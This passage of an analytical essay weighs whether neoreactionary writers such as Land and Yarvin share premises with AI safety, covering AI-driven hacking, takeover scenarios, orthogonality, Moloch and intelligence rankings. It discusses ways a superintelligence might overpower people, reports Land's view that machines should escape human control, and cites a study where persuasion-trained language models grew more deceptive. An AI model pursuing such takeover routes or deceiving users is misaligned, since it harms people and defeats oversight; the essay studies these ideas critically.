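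Cryptography is a harder test, because mathematicians attack the main methods in public for years before anybody relies on them. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency told other agencies to strengthen their encryption after AI companies reported discoveries that affected some systems in use. The agency called these discoveries a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA and two other government bodies also said that AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to encryption. Anthropic's finding was a theoretical method that the company said nobody could currently use for a practical attack, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

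Mathematics is the clearest test of Yarvin's claim that few patterns remain above the level of a very smart human, because it doesn't require measuring intelligence. In the autumn of 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the proof as unverified. By 26 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, was treating the hypothesis as proved, and he reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If other mathematicians confirm that the statement checked in Lean is the Riemann Hypothesis, Yarvin's claim will be hard to defend, at least in mathematics.

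Yarvin's point about ignorance holds up better. In all these cases the machine had everything it needed in the code or the axioms. Even the protein system learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that experimenters had measured in laboratories. A machine designing a plague, or predicting what a general would do in a coup, might be limited mainly by missing facts. It would then have to run experiments, which take time and are easier to notice than thinking.

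The damage has also been small so far. At the end of October, Mowshowitz (2026) described a wave of hacks in *AI #192*. People who break into systems to report their weaknesses carried out most of the important ones. He thought this luck would run out.

### From "no magic" to "no danger"

Even with better evidence about hacking, Yarvin's argument wouldn't support his conclusion that there is no risk. He shows, at most, that intelligence isn't magic, but many things that aren't magic are dangerous.

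In June 2026, Mike Masnick, founder of the American technology site Techdirt, wrote that people in the industry had told him Mythos was good and useful but "not magical". He was writing because the US government had just put export controls on its newest versions, much as it does with weapons.

Yarvin's essay makes the gap easy to miss because it concentrates on Yudkowsky's most elaborate story, in which a machine emails a laboratory that unknowingly builds the deadly bacteria. The commenter who brought up Log4Shell agreed that this was an overdetailed fantasy and thought it had hurt Yudkowsky's case. But the commenter could imagine a machine winning with an ordinary virus or with "old fashioned clanking robots", and added that only one path has to work. If there were ten independent paths, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or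 about 40%. That figure may be too high, since the paths probably aren't independent. If machines turn out to be bad at keeping secrets, for example, that might block all ten.

People can also accept everything that machines have done since 2022 and still doubt that AI will end humanity. Jerry Kaplan, the lecturer whom Mounk interviewed, has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, but he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Newport shares Yarvin's disbelief in superintelligence but still thinks that AI companies are doing something dangerous. Yarvin could have taken that position without changing anything he says about the curve.

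### Yarvin against Land

Neither of Yarvin's arguments depends on the AI's goals, so he doesn't need to deny orthogonality. An AI without hands is equally helpless whether its goal is paperclips or world peace, and neither goal helps it measure a nose. Yarvin instead denies that superior intelligence would bring enough power to overwhelm people. Without that step, the founders' argument no longer leads to doom, even if every other step is sound.

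Diminishing returns to intelligence would also undermine most of Land's position. Land expects minds that put intelligence first to outcompete all others, but they can do so only if more intelligence keeps bringing more power. If the returns fade just above the human level, a machine that puts all its resources into becoming more intelligent will lose to one that puts some into guards and fuel. The two also disagree about whether to call such a machine a slave. Yarvin is content to do so, while Land thinks that a slave is not fully an intelligence.

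Land and Yarvin hold incompatible views about AI, and they object to alignment research for different reasons. Land thinks that it would fail and that nobody should want it to succeed. Yarvin thinks that the problem it tries to solve doesn't exist. He has no objection to people controlling machines and assumes that they will, so he agrees with Yudkowsky that people ought to be in charge.

Yarvin's politics also fits awkwardly with his view of AI. He ends the essay by arguing that power comes from organisation, that the most effective body in any civilisation is its government, and that every effective large organisation has one person in command. This supports his view that a lone genius in a box can't do much. But thousands of copies of one machine, with the same aim and taking orders from the same place, would be a more perfect monarchy than any in history. And if controlling a government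 is the best route to power, a machine could gain power without hacking anything if people put it in charge.

### An invitation to AI-risk researchers

The argument about government belongs to an appeal to the people whose beliefs Yarvin has just been mocking. Yarvin says that he has never heard of a conscious charlatan among AI-risk researchers. He calls them "amazing people" who need a mission, and he offers them a different one. He presents his case as a theorem, "the only effective altruism is monarchism", which he claims to derive from two lemmas:

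- **Lemma A.** The most potentially effective organisation in any civilisation is the government, because it has the most resources and a monopoly of force.
- **Lemma B.** All effective large organisations, including armies, restaurants, film productions and even the Centre for Effective Altruism, work as monarchies, with one person commanding from the top.

Yarvin concludes that an effective altruist should try to establish an effective and altruistic government, which he says has to be a monarchy. He prefers to call it an "accountable monarchy".

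The word "accountable" undermines the proof, because the head of a charity or a restaurant chain usually answers to a board and has to obey laws that others make and enforce. Those limits may be why firms with one commander work well, and a sovereign has none unless somebody imposes them. One commenter replaced "effective" with "destructive" in Lemma A, and the same two reasons support that version equally well.

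The passage is partly a joke, and nothing in it shows that any researcher took up the offer. It does show that Yarvin thought people who worry about AI already read him, or might start to, and that he expected them to enjoy a political argument written as lemmas. This is some evidence for the recruitment claim, or at least for an attempt at recruitment. But he wrote it about fifteen years after he began blogging, so it can't explain where either movement came from.

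### Yarvin on chatbots and jobs

Yarvin held to his view after chatbots had brought AI to wide public attention. In November 2023 he appeared on a podcast with the science writer Razib Khan. According to the episode description by Khan (2023), in *Curtis Yarvin*, he said that he did not believe AI threatened humanity's existence and that he expected it to extend what people can do.

By 2026 Yarvin was using AI every day and had begun to worry about it. In February he told the British podcaster Peter McCormack that AI "really works", in an interview that Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He said he was stopping the programmers at his company from writing code by hand. Problems that would once have taken a week now took two hours, though he still had to guide Claude closely when the work was new to it. He intended to take Claude to his family court case instead of his lawyers.

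Yarvin worried about AI's effect on work. He thought that AI might have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which destroyed many livelihoods early on, and he expected translators, graphic designers and accountants to suffer. He compared AI to oil. In a country with a lot of oil, a handful of people can produce most of the national income, and nobody needs the labour of the rest. The rest then have to get their living through politics, which he thinks is how a country turns into Venezuela. He thinks a good government would try to make sure that somebody needs every healthy person's work.

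Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who worry about AI for reasons closer to Yudkowsky's, made the same comparison in a 2025 series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. They argued that people who are no longer needed lose the means to make those in power listen to them. Yarvin didn't draw that conclusion about machines, and he told McCormack that AI progress might well level off. But the comparison weakens his old argument about electricity, because if a few owners can produce everything with machines, most people will have no control over the power switch.

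He also became interested in what chatbots believe, and in January he published a post called "Redpilling Claude". *In Defense of Mencius Moldbug* (darthcoder, 2026) dates it to the 13th. To "redpill" people is to convert them to a truth that respectable opinion supposedly hides, and Yarvin helped bring the phrase into right-wing politics in 2007. A conversation can't change the underlying model, so any conversion would have ended with the chat. Still, a person who tries to change a chatbot's politics presumably thinks that the same machine could have different values and be just as clever. Bostrom would agree, but Land would say that such values won't last once a machine is clever enough.

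This does not make AI central to Yarvin's politics. According to *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (Beauchamp, 2026), his long essays from later in 2026 are about a monarchist revolution and the American midterm elections. Beauchamp complains that Yarvin's political writing looks like argument but lacks the substance. Yarvin's essay on intelligence is better, because its claims are definite enough for Log4Shell and Mythos to count as evidence against them.

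### Neoreactionaries who wanted humans in charge

Other neoreactionaries took the prospect of superintelligence seriously and wanted people to control it. The clearest examples come from More Right, a group blog that Anissimov helped start in 2013 and that was named in response to LessWrong.

One of its writers was Nyan, the blogger who asked Land to separate what was possible from what was desirable, and who had earlier been a regular contributor to LessWrong. In the question, which Land quotes in "Will-to-Think", Nyan said he wanted to steer the future toward human and posthuman flourishing, and described himself as "a human-supremacist, rather than cosmist". He seems to have used "cosmist" to mean someone who would build godlike machines even at humanity's expense. He was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that an unconstrained intelligence explosion was possible and feasible,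 but he objected to it because of his values.

Another More Right writer, Warg Franklin, turned the same wish into a political programme in a post called "Capturing Gnon", neoreactionary slang for "nature or nature's God". He named four processes that had shaped human beings: capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. Each had done people good in the past, he argued, but would harm them when circumstances changed. He concluded that people should contain these processes and put them to use. For the economy, this meant containing its productive force and "planning for a controlled techno-singularity". He admitted that he didn't know how to do any of it.

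Franklin's programme has a similar aim to Friendly AI, and it is as neoreactionary as anything by Yarvin, since Franklin also wanted patriarchy, eugenics and a strong hierarchy. He wanted a strong ruler partly because he feared uncontrolled competition. Alexander quoted the passage in "Meditations on Moloch" and called this the strongest argument for authoritarianism, although he preferred a friendly superintelligence to a king.

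Anissimov's own later views are harder to establish. As MIRI's media director he had explained the danger of unfriendly AI to the public, and in 2013, already a neoreactionary, he told Land that the economy must serve something beyond itself. He was defending human ends, but that doesn't show he still expected a badly designed superintelligence to kill people, because Yarvin also wants machines to serve people and expects no trouble from them. Given his old job and his associates at More Right, Anissimov probably continued to take the risk seriously. A dated statement from after his conversion would be much stronger evidence.

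Pollack describes the dispute as a tension within neoreactionary thought, but he uses "orthogonality" very differently from Bostrom. For Pollack, an "orthogonalist" believes that some purposes stand above any means of reaching them. On this view, we eat in order to live, and an economy exists to relieve poverty and free people for other things. When economic growth becomes its own purpose, the orthogonalist objects that means and ends have changed places. Bostrom's thesis does not require any higher purposes to exist.

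So when Pollack sides with "the monkeys", he rejects Land's values without saying whether a superintelligence is likely or what it would do. One of his readers was surprised that Land, who had written so much about Gnon, would deny a purpose outside the human mind. Pollack replied that evolution is outside the mind too, so a purpose isn't higher just because it comes from outside.

### Neoreaction's three branches

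Neoreactionaries noticed that they disagreed with each other. In 2013 a blogger called Spandrell sorted them into three branches, and Land and others adopted the scheme and called it "the trichotomy".

*Techno-commercialists*, including Land and Yarvin, want competing company-states and free markets. *Religious traditionalists* want monarchy, church and family, with authority that comes from God. *Ethno-nationalists* put the survival and dominance of a people or race first. The three branches agreed on little except that democracy and equality were mistakes.

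Only the first branch has much reason to like Land's view of AI. A traditionalist who believes God made human beings for a purpose has little reason to welcome a machine that replaces them, and Pollack's reply to Land gives a version of this objection. A nationalist who wants his people to last forever should also object, since a machine that killed everybody would kill them too. These are inferences from what each branch values. Most writers in the second and third branches said little about superintelligence, perhaps because they thought it was nonsense.

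Even within the first branch, membership doesn't determine a writer's position on AI risk, as Yarvin and Land show. The More Right writers also don't fit neatly into any of the three branches. Franklin, for example, wanted economic growth, a "rational theocracy" and eugenics.

### What is left of "neoreaction rejects alignment"

The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | Could machines overpower people? | Should people stay in control? | Is alignment worth working on? |
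|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, and they will | No | No, it would fail and shouldn't succeed |
| Yarvin | No | Yes | No, there is no danger to prevent |
| Franklin and Nyan | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, in aim if not under that name |

The claim that neoreaction rejects alignment is therefore false of the movement as a whole. It is true of the two best-known writers, Land and Yarvin, but their reasons contradict each other, so no single neoreactionary objection to AI safety could mark the boundary between the movements. Anyone who cites the rejection against the shared-roots thesis has to specify whose rejection they mean, because Land's is evidence that he doesn't share Yudkowsky's values, while Yarvin's is evidence only that he doesn't share Yudkowsky's forecast.

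Franklin and Nyan are a problem for opponents of the thesis because they were neoreactionaries who accepted much of what AI safety's founders believed about machines. Land and Yarvin, who reject alignment, formed their outlook before LessWrong existed. Nyan came to neoreaction from LessWrong and Anissimov from MIRI, and both defended human ends against Land. This pattern suggests that some rationalists changed their politics but kept their beliefs about AI, though two people are far too few to establish it and Anissimov's beliefs are partly a guess. Even so, the writings of Land and Yarvin, the movement's two most famous members, are a poor guide to what its recruits from the rationalist community believed.

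## Shared words and shared premises

Rationalists and neoreactionaries have picked up some of the same vocabulary from years of answering each other online. Critics often treat the shared words as evidence of shared beliefs, which can be a mistake. People can use a word without holding the belief it came from, as atheists do when they say "goodbye", which began as "God be with you".

One way to check whether two writers agree is to replace a word they share with what each means by it, and see whether both would still accept the sentence. "Alignment" fails this check because Land uses it to mean that people should cooperate with what is happening anyway. The check can also reveal agreement between people who use different words. Someone who has never heard of the basic AI drives may think that ambitious people of every kind want money and allies, which is much the same belief.

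The common-premises claim requires a belief that Yudkowsky and Yarvin both hold and without which each writer's conclusion would not follow. Their shared belief that computers run on electricity, for example, isn't enough.

### What Alexander took from Land

Alexander posted "Meditations on Moloch" on 30 July 2014, nine months after his rebuttal of neoreaction. No other well-known rationalist essay comes so close to Land's thinking. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem "Howl" for whatever was destroying his generation. Alexander uses it for a kind of competition in which people give up something they value to get ahead, their rivals do the same, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up.

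One of his examples comes from an older essay he wrote against libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each makes $1,000 a month. Each also pollutes the water, which costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If everyone runs one, everyone makes $700. But an owner who switches his filter off makes $999, while the others make $699. Every owner has the same incentive to switch off, and if they all do, profits fall back to zero.

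Alexander thinks that competition works in roughly the same way in arms races, sweatshops and scientific publishing. He expects it to eventually eliminate everything people care about, including art and love, because a competitor could gain an edge by giving up any of it. People have avoided this so far because resources have been plentiful, people can physically endure only so much, firms and politicians have to please somebody, and people sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to remove most of these protections.

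He then takes up Gnon, the neoreactionaries' name for nature or nature's God, a phrase that echoes the Declaration of Independence. The name was useful because the movement's Christians and atheists could agree that reality punishes societies that ignore it without settling whether anyone had designed the punishment. Since they adopted the word to leave that disagreement alone, their use of it is poor evidence of what any of them believes. Some Christians wouldn't accept even the point of agreement. A writer for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy thinks Land's Gnon is wrong, and doubts that the New York Times reporter who wrote about Alexander's circle could have explained why.

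Land wants societies to obey Gnon. Alexander identifies Gnon with Moloch and says people should placate it only as much as they must to avoid starvation and invasion, until they are strong enough to get rid of it.

| Claim | Land | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Competition strips away whatever doesn't help anyone compete | Yes | Yes |
| It also produced the things we value | Yes, and nothing else could have | Yes, by accident |
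| A community can wall itself off from it | No | Not for long |
| Superintelligent machines will settle the matter | Yes | Yes |
| Such a machine could keep human goals | No | Yes |
| One power could end the competition for good | No | Yes |
| People should welcome whatever wins | Yes | No |

Alexander blames the disagreement on a single mistake. He says Land went "99.9% of the path" to the truth about the future but missed orthogonality. The last two rows suggest a wider gap. Even if Land were convinced that a superintelligence could keep human goals, he would still think that nothing can stop selection, and he would see no reason to put people first. At a seminar years earlier, a professor asked him how one of his ideas related to human experience. According to Prospect's *Nick Land the alt-writer*, Land replied that human experience deserved about as much study as the experience of sea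 slugs.

The agreement in the first four rows is real, and Alexander's argument needs most of it, since nobody would need a machine to end competition if competition weren't a threat. But he didn't have to get it from Land. The economist Thomas Malthus described the trap two centuries ago, and Alexander draws openly on Bostrom and on Robin Hanson, an economist who expects future digital minds to compete until they live at subsistence level. Even the image that sounds most like Land, evolution as a blind idiot god, is Yudkowsky's. *Eldritch Analogies*, a LessWrong wiki page by gilch and Multicore, points out that it comes from his essay "An Alien God", which is much older than Alexander's.

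Alexander did take the name Gnon and Franklin's list of the processes that shaped humanity from neoreactionaries. He says that he may agree with Franklin more than he has ever agreed with anyone, but he objects that Franklin's walled garden will lose to everyone outside it. Land would have made the same objection.

Alexander also accepts part of the case for monarchy. He argues that a king who has already won power has nobody left to compete with and could therefore act for the good of the whole country. He thinks people malign this argument unfairly, but he objects that everyone would then depend on the whims of one man, who might be someone like Stalin. (Real kings also still have to compete for the loyalty of their generals and officials.) He would rather give the position to a superintelligence with human values, which he calls a Gardener and which nobody could vote out.

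Alexander and Yarvin both think that undivided power can solve problems that divided power can't, and Alexander's solution depends on this premise. But he draws no conclusion from it about human governments, and he had spent the previous autumn arguing that kings govern badly.

In an episode on the essay, the podcast Very Bad Wizards asked whether Alexander was "a little too friendly" to Land's social Darwinism. Alexander is sympathetic to Land's forecast but strongly opposes his advice.

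Other people think the forecast is wrong, so sharing it does distinguish Land and Alexander from much of the public. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and argues that niceness might well win if they were only 95% selfish. In the fish farm example, an owner who values each neighbour's dollar at five cents gets about $51 of value from running a $300 filter, counting the dollar he saves himself. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents for the filter to be worth running. But mild generosity might be enough to get some owners to organise a rule that everybody must run a filter, and even the selfish owners would gain from it. How often people manage this is partly a historical question, but Land and Alexander both expect them to fail in the end.

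The word "Moloch" has also spread independently of Land. "Moloch's Bargain", a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford, reports that language models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users became more deceptive as they became more successful. A 6.3% rise in sales, for instance, came with 14% more deceptive marketing. A writer at the linguistics blog Language Log was puzzled by the title and traced it through the paper's bibliography to Alexander, and from him to Ginsberg. Someone can use "Moloch" in this sense without knowing anything about neoreaction, although anyone who reads Alexander's essay to the end will come across Land.

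### The basilisk and hyperstition

Roko's basilisk and Land's hyperstition resemble each other, but critics made the connection, and there is little sign that either side borrowed from the other. According to the profile that Kritik Bakis reposted, the artificial intelligence Land described in 1993 assembles itself from "enemy resources", by which he meant mankind. Roko's machine also gets its future victims to build it.

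The two ideas work differently. Roko's threat succeeds only if a simulated copy of you counts as you and you can predict what the machine will do. The machine also needs a reason to carry out the punishment once it exists, when torturing anyone can no longer speed up its arrival. Roko took that reason from LessWrong's discussions of decision theory, where Yudkowsky had argued that an agent can do well by sticking to a policy that others can foresee. Hyperstition requires none of these conditions, nor even a threat. For example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can become true because customers withdraw their money until it does.

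Hyperstition is therefore such a broad idea that a resemblance to it proves very little. Zoda (2021), a master's thesis, applies it to neoreactionaries themselves and the myths through which they spread their politics. The resemblance may also simply come from the surrounding culture. *The Terminator*, released in 1984, is about a machine that reaches back in time to secure its own existence, and Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, counts Land among the writers who are antennae of the culture around them rather than curators of a culture they inherited.

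People also repeat the basilisk story without believing it. Elon Musk and Grimes bonded over a joke about it (New Statesman, 2025), and Yudkowsky later said he had never accepted Roko's conclusion.

### The premises side by side

The table below lists the main writers' beliefs about AI and politics, with a text for each entry. The entry for Anissimov's beliefs about AI is based on "Yes, the Singularity Is the Biggest Threat to Humanity", a 2011 post on his blog Accelerating Future that he wrote before he became a neoreactionary. The entry for his politics is based on later writings, including the short book *A Critique of Democracy* (2015).

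| Premise | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Land | Yarvin | Anissimov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can far exceed the human level | Held: *Creating Friendly AI* | Held: "Pythia Unbound" | Unclear: he grants it for argument's sake in *The diminishing returns of intelligence* | Held: 2011 post |
| Self-improvement will run away | Held by Yudkowsky, likely for Bostrom: *Creating Friendly AI*, *Superintelligence* | Held: "More thought" | Denied: *The diminishing returns of intelligence* | Held: 2011 post |
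| Goals are independent of intelligence | Held: *The Superintelligent Will* | Denied: "Against Orthogonality" | Unclear: "Redpilling Claude" suggests that he might agree | Held: 2011 post |
| Humans lose control by default | Held: *Superintelligence* | Held: "Pythia Unbound" | Denied: *The diminishing returns of intelligence* | Held: 2011 post |
| That would be bad | Held: *Creating Friendly AI* | Denied: "Will-to-Think" | Probably held: interview with McCormack | Held: 2011 post |
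| Deliberate steering can work | Held in principle: *Creating Friendly AI* | Denied: "Hell-Baked" | Unclear: he sees no danger to steer around in *The diminishing returns of intelligence* | Held: 2011 post |
| IQ differences should shape who rules | Unclear: no such argument in *The Superintelligent Will* or *Creating Friendly AI* | Held as a forecast: Haider on "hyperracism" | Unclear: his case in "A Formalist Manifesto" rests on ownership | Unclear: he rejects equality on More Right |
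| Democracy should be replaced | Unclear: Yudkowsky only declares himself hostile to neoreaction, in Haider's quotation | Held: *The Dark Enlightenment* | Held: *The diminishing returns of intelligence* | Held: *A Critique of Democracy* |

Anissimov's column is the most useful for assessing the common-premises claim, because he held all the founders' premises about AI in 2011 and was calling for the end of democracy a few years later. Nothing in the first six rows required or prevented that change. Beliefs about AI can vary independently of beliefs about government, so agreement about one is weak evidence of agreement about the other.

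Yarvin's entry on IQ may surprise people who have read him on race, but his argument for monarchy depends on secure ownership and a single chain of command, and it would work just as well if everyone had the same IQ. In 2008 he suggested that licensed pilots might choose a new ruler for America, because strangers already trusted them with their lives. This criterion tests competence and character, though pilots are presumably more intelligent than average.

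### Ranking people by intelligence

The dispute over alignment does not weaken the eugenics version of the thesis, because Land and Yudkowsky could both believe that intelligent people matter more than others and still disagree about whether to control a machine smarter than humans.

The evidence concerns several beliefs that are easy to confuse. Most psychologists accept that people differ in measured intelligence and that the difference is partly inherited. The belief that racial groups differ in average intelligence for genetic reasons is much more contested. No experiment could establish that cleverer people are worth more, or that they should have more power or more children. Holding one of these beliefs doesn't commit anyone to the next.

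Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, describes coming across an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. As an example of the blunt statements he liked, Bostrom wrote that Black people are more stupid than white people, and said he thought it was true. He explained that he meant average IQ, then used a racial slur to illustrate how outsiders would hear the statement.

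Bostrom released the email himself in January 2023, with an apology, after learning that someone was searching the list's archives. He called the email disgusting and said it had not represented his views even when he wrote it. He said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was not his field and that he would leave the question to others. Critics took this to mean that he had apologised for the language but kept the claim. Bostrom has since reported that Oxford, after an investigation, judged his apology sincere and did not consider him a racist.

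The email is good evidence that in 1996 he held a belief about average IQ that many neoreactionaries share. But he didn't connect it with AI or with who should govern.

Critics could find a closer connection in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom makes the best-known argument for AI risk and also considers selecting embryos for intelligence. He estimates that choosing the most promising of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 19. Parents would make the choice, and he compares embryos without mentioning race. His argument for AI risk doesn't depend on embryo selection working, though.

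Alexander's email, which he wrote in February 2014 to the blogger Topher Brennan (not the Brennan who criticised the TESCREAL label), is about neoreaction itself. He asked Brennan to keep it secret, but Brennan published it in February 2021, after the New York Times ran a critical article about Slate Star Codex. Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity", the claim of inherited differences between populations, was probably partly correct or at least hard to disprove. He thought neoreactionaries wrote a great deal of rubbish and a few valuable things. He hoped to talk them out of monarchy and their hostility to feminism while they kept what he thought they had right.

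Alexander wrote this between his rebuttal and "Meditations on Moloch", so it indicates what he thought at the time of both. His private opposition to monarchy matches what he said in public. But anyone who had read only the rebuttal would have underestimated how much he agreed with neoreactionaries about race. This is the best evidence that a leading rationalist shared a belief with the movement, though that belief is unrelated to AI.

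Opinions of Alexander differ accordingly. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a blog post that quotes Sandifer at length, accuses him of helping to promote far-right ideas. The email supports that charge on race but is evidence against it on monarchy. The writer for Mere Orthodoxy believes the view of human beings common among rationalists undermines human sacredness. That writer regards many people in Alexander's circle as worst enemies, but still thought the Times had treated them unfairly.

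Neoreactionaries go further than either Bostrom or Alexander. In 2009 Yarvin wrote that genetic differences were the simplest explanation of why European colonists had found that Africans made better slaves than American Indians did. Land ties inherited intelligence directly to AI. In his 2014 post "IQ Shredders", he accepts the objection that cities he admires, such as Singapore, use up the intelligence they depend on, because they attract clever people who then have very few children. He suggests that the most hard-line capitalist answer would be to turn the human species into intelligent machines before that intelligence runs out, though he didn't expect other reactionaries to like the idea.

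The philosopher Vincent Le found the same priority in Land's work. In a 2018 article quoted on Collegium Wikia, a fan-made encyclopedia, Le argues that Land regards racial conflict as trivial compared with the arrival of an artificially intelligent species. So Land ranks people by intelligence, but he ranks every human being below the machine on the same scale. He thinks greater intelligence makes a being more worth having in the world. It would be damaging for AI safety to share that premise, but the founders' project contradicts it, since they want to stop a more intelligent machine from replacing less intelligent people.

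### Two senses of intelligence

Defenders of AI safety say that their argument uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to reach goals, and requires no claim about groups of people. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put this into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many different environments, and simple environments count for more.

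Unlike Υ, an IQ score gives a person's position among other people. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Yarvin's superintelligence, with an IQ of 14,000, would be about 927 standard deviations above the average, and no population is large enough to make such a score meaningful. A machine with a very high Υ might be dangerous whether or not human groups differ in IQ.

In practice people sometimes mix the two senses. In 2023 Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*. The statement also described average IQ differences between racial groups. The definition covers reasoning, planning and learning from experience, so using it doesn't make the claim about GPT-4 a claim about race. The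 choice of source may still reflect what the researchers had been reading, or how little they checked it.

The other reply is that the opinions of some founders are not premises of the field. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and introduced the statistical idea of correlation, yet a pollster who calculates a correlation isn't relying on eugenics. To show that she is, a critic would have to find a step in her calculation that works only if Galton was right about breeding.

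Silva and Oduro think the inheritance shows up in which threats the field considers serious. They quote Hinton's remark that digital minds replacing people is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". But Hinton did not get this ranking from the Extropians.

They also examine the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which set out when a company must add safeguards. Most have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The gap may be a serious fault, but it is very different from a belief that clever people are worth more, and a rule about nerve agents does not depend on any idea about IQ.

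### Who should decide

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky's clearest statement about whose wishes should count, proposes that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He included everybody and gave their wishes equal weight, regardless of intelligence. One of his reasons for including everybody was that programmers who put in only their own wishes would be behaving like jerks.

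Critics can fairly reply that the machine would act on what people would want if they were wiser and thought faster, rather than on what they say they want, and that a small group of programmers would decide how to work this out, without a public vote. The proposal counts everyone's interests equally, but its procedure is undemocratic. Yarvin's company-state is also undemocratic, but unlike the proposal, it doesn't count everyone's interests equally. Its managers answer to shareholders, and residents who dislike the result can only leave.

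Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is a harder text for his defenders. He asks what would happen if a new technology let any small group destroy civilisation. He argues that only extremely intrusive policing and effective global government might prevent this, and imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He doesn't recommend building such a system now. The system would be authoritarian, but an elected government could adopt it. Yarvin objects to elections, and would want to abolish them even in a world with no dangerous technology.

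### What textual evidence could settle it

For a single writer, the best evidence would be a passage that uses the belief to reach the conclusion. If Bostrom had argued that superintelligence is dangerous because unintelligent voters would control it, ranking people would be a premise of his case for AI risk. An email in which he states a belief about IQ but bases no argument on it can't show that it is. Private letters are better evidence of a writer's sincerity than published essays, as Alexander's email shows, but a reader still has to check whether the published argument depends on the belief the letter reveals. Dates also matter. Anissimov's 2011 post can't show that he held both sets of beliefs at once, but a 2014 text in which he still warned about unfriendly AI would.

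The writings of a few founders are too small a sample to judge today's field. Silva and Oduro classified their 2,182 safety papers by title and abstract, which show what a paper is about but usually not what its argument depends on. Researchers could read a random 300 of those papers in full, recording how each defines intelligence, whether any step compares groups of people, and whether the conclusion holds without that step. If none of the 300 depended on such a comparison, the share among all 2,182 would very probably be below about 1%. If a substantial number did, the defenders' reply about definitions would be wrong, regardless of what Bostrom wrote in 1996.

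## Shared readers, staff and donors

Yarvin's blog is almost two years older than LessWrong, so Breitbart's 2016 guide to the alt-right was wrong to trace neoreaction's beginnings to the forum. Rationalists and neoreactionaries could still have grown up in one community, though, because the rationalists were already writing elsewhere before LessWrong started in 2009.

### Yarvin at Overcoming Bias

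Yudkowsky wrote many of LessWrong's best-known essays for Overcoming Bias, an earlier blog he shared with Robin Hanson. Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, five months before Yarvin's blog.

Klint Finley's TechCrunch article *Geeks for Monarchy* (Finley, 2013) traces Yarvin's start to the comments on another blog, 2Blowhards. He soon found Overcoming Bias. A user in the LessWrong thread *NRx vs Prog Assumptions* names Yarvin's visits there as one of the two main connections between the groups, the other being Anissimov. *Neoreactionary movement*, a wiki page hostile to neoreaction, says he commented on the blog extensively. These two accounts of his visits are recollections, and one may have been copied from the other.

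Yarvin's dispute with Hanson is better documented. Hanson had proposed *futarchy*, in which voters choose a country's goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them. Yarvin attacked the idea on his blog, and the two debated it publicly in California in January 2010. Yarvin had also written a post mocking Bayesians, people who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a mathematical rule, a description that closely fits Yudkowsky. Miller's *LW mentioned in influential 2016 Milo article on the Alt-Right* (2017), a LessWrong post about the Breitbart guide, drew several replies about this period, including one from a reader who remembered mutual dislike between Yarvin and both Hanson and Yudkowsky.

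Yarvin had contact with the rationalists' founders early in his blogging career. This supports the claim that neoreactionaries and rationalists shared a community, at least in his case. It is much weaker evidence that their ideas share an origin, because he had set out his politics in his first post and spent his time at Overcoming Bias disagreeing with his hosts.

### Neoreactionaries in LessWrong's surveys

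LessWrong surveyed its readers online for several years, and three of the surveys counted reactionaries or neoreactionaries.

| Year | Respondents | Label | Number who chose it | Share | "Conservative" on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | Reactionary | 30 | 2.5% | 24 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Reactionary | 40 | 2.4% | 16 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Neoreactionary | 29 | 1.9% | 23 |

Defenders of LessWrong usually cite the share, which is small. In 2014, 39% of respondents called themselves social democrats, 28% liberals and 25% libertarians. *2014 Survey Results* even lists more futarchists (41) than neoreactionaries. Critics could reasonably point to the last column. On the same question, people who wanted to undo democracy outnumbered ordinary conservatives three years running, which would be very strange in almost any other group of Americans, Britons and Canadians. (The comparison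 is a little unfair, since 67 people chose "conservative" in 2014 from a shorter list that had no neoreactionary option.)

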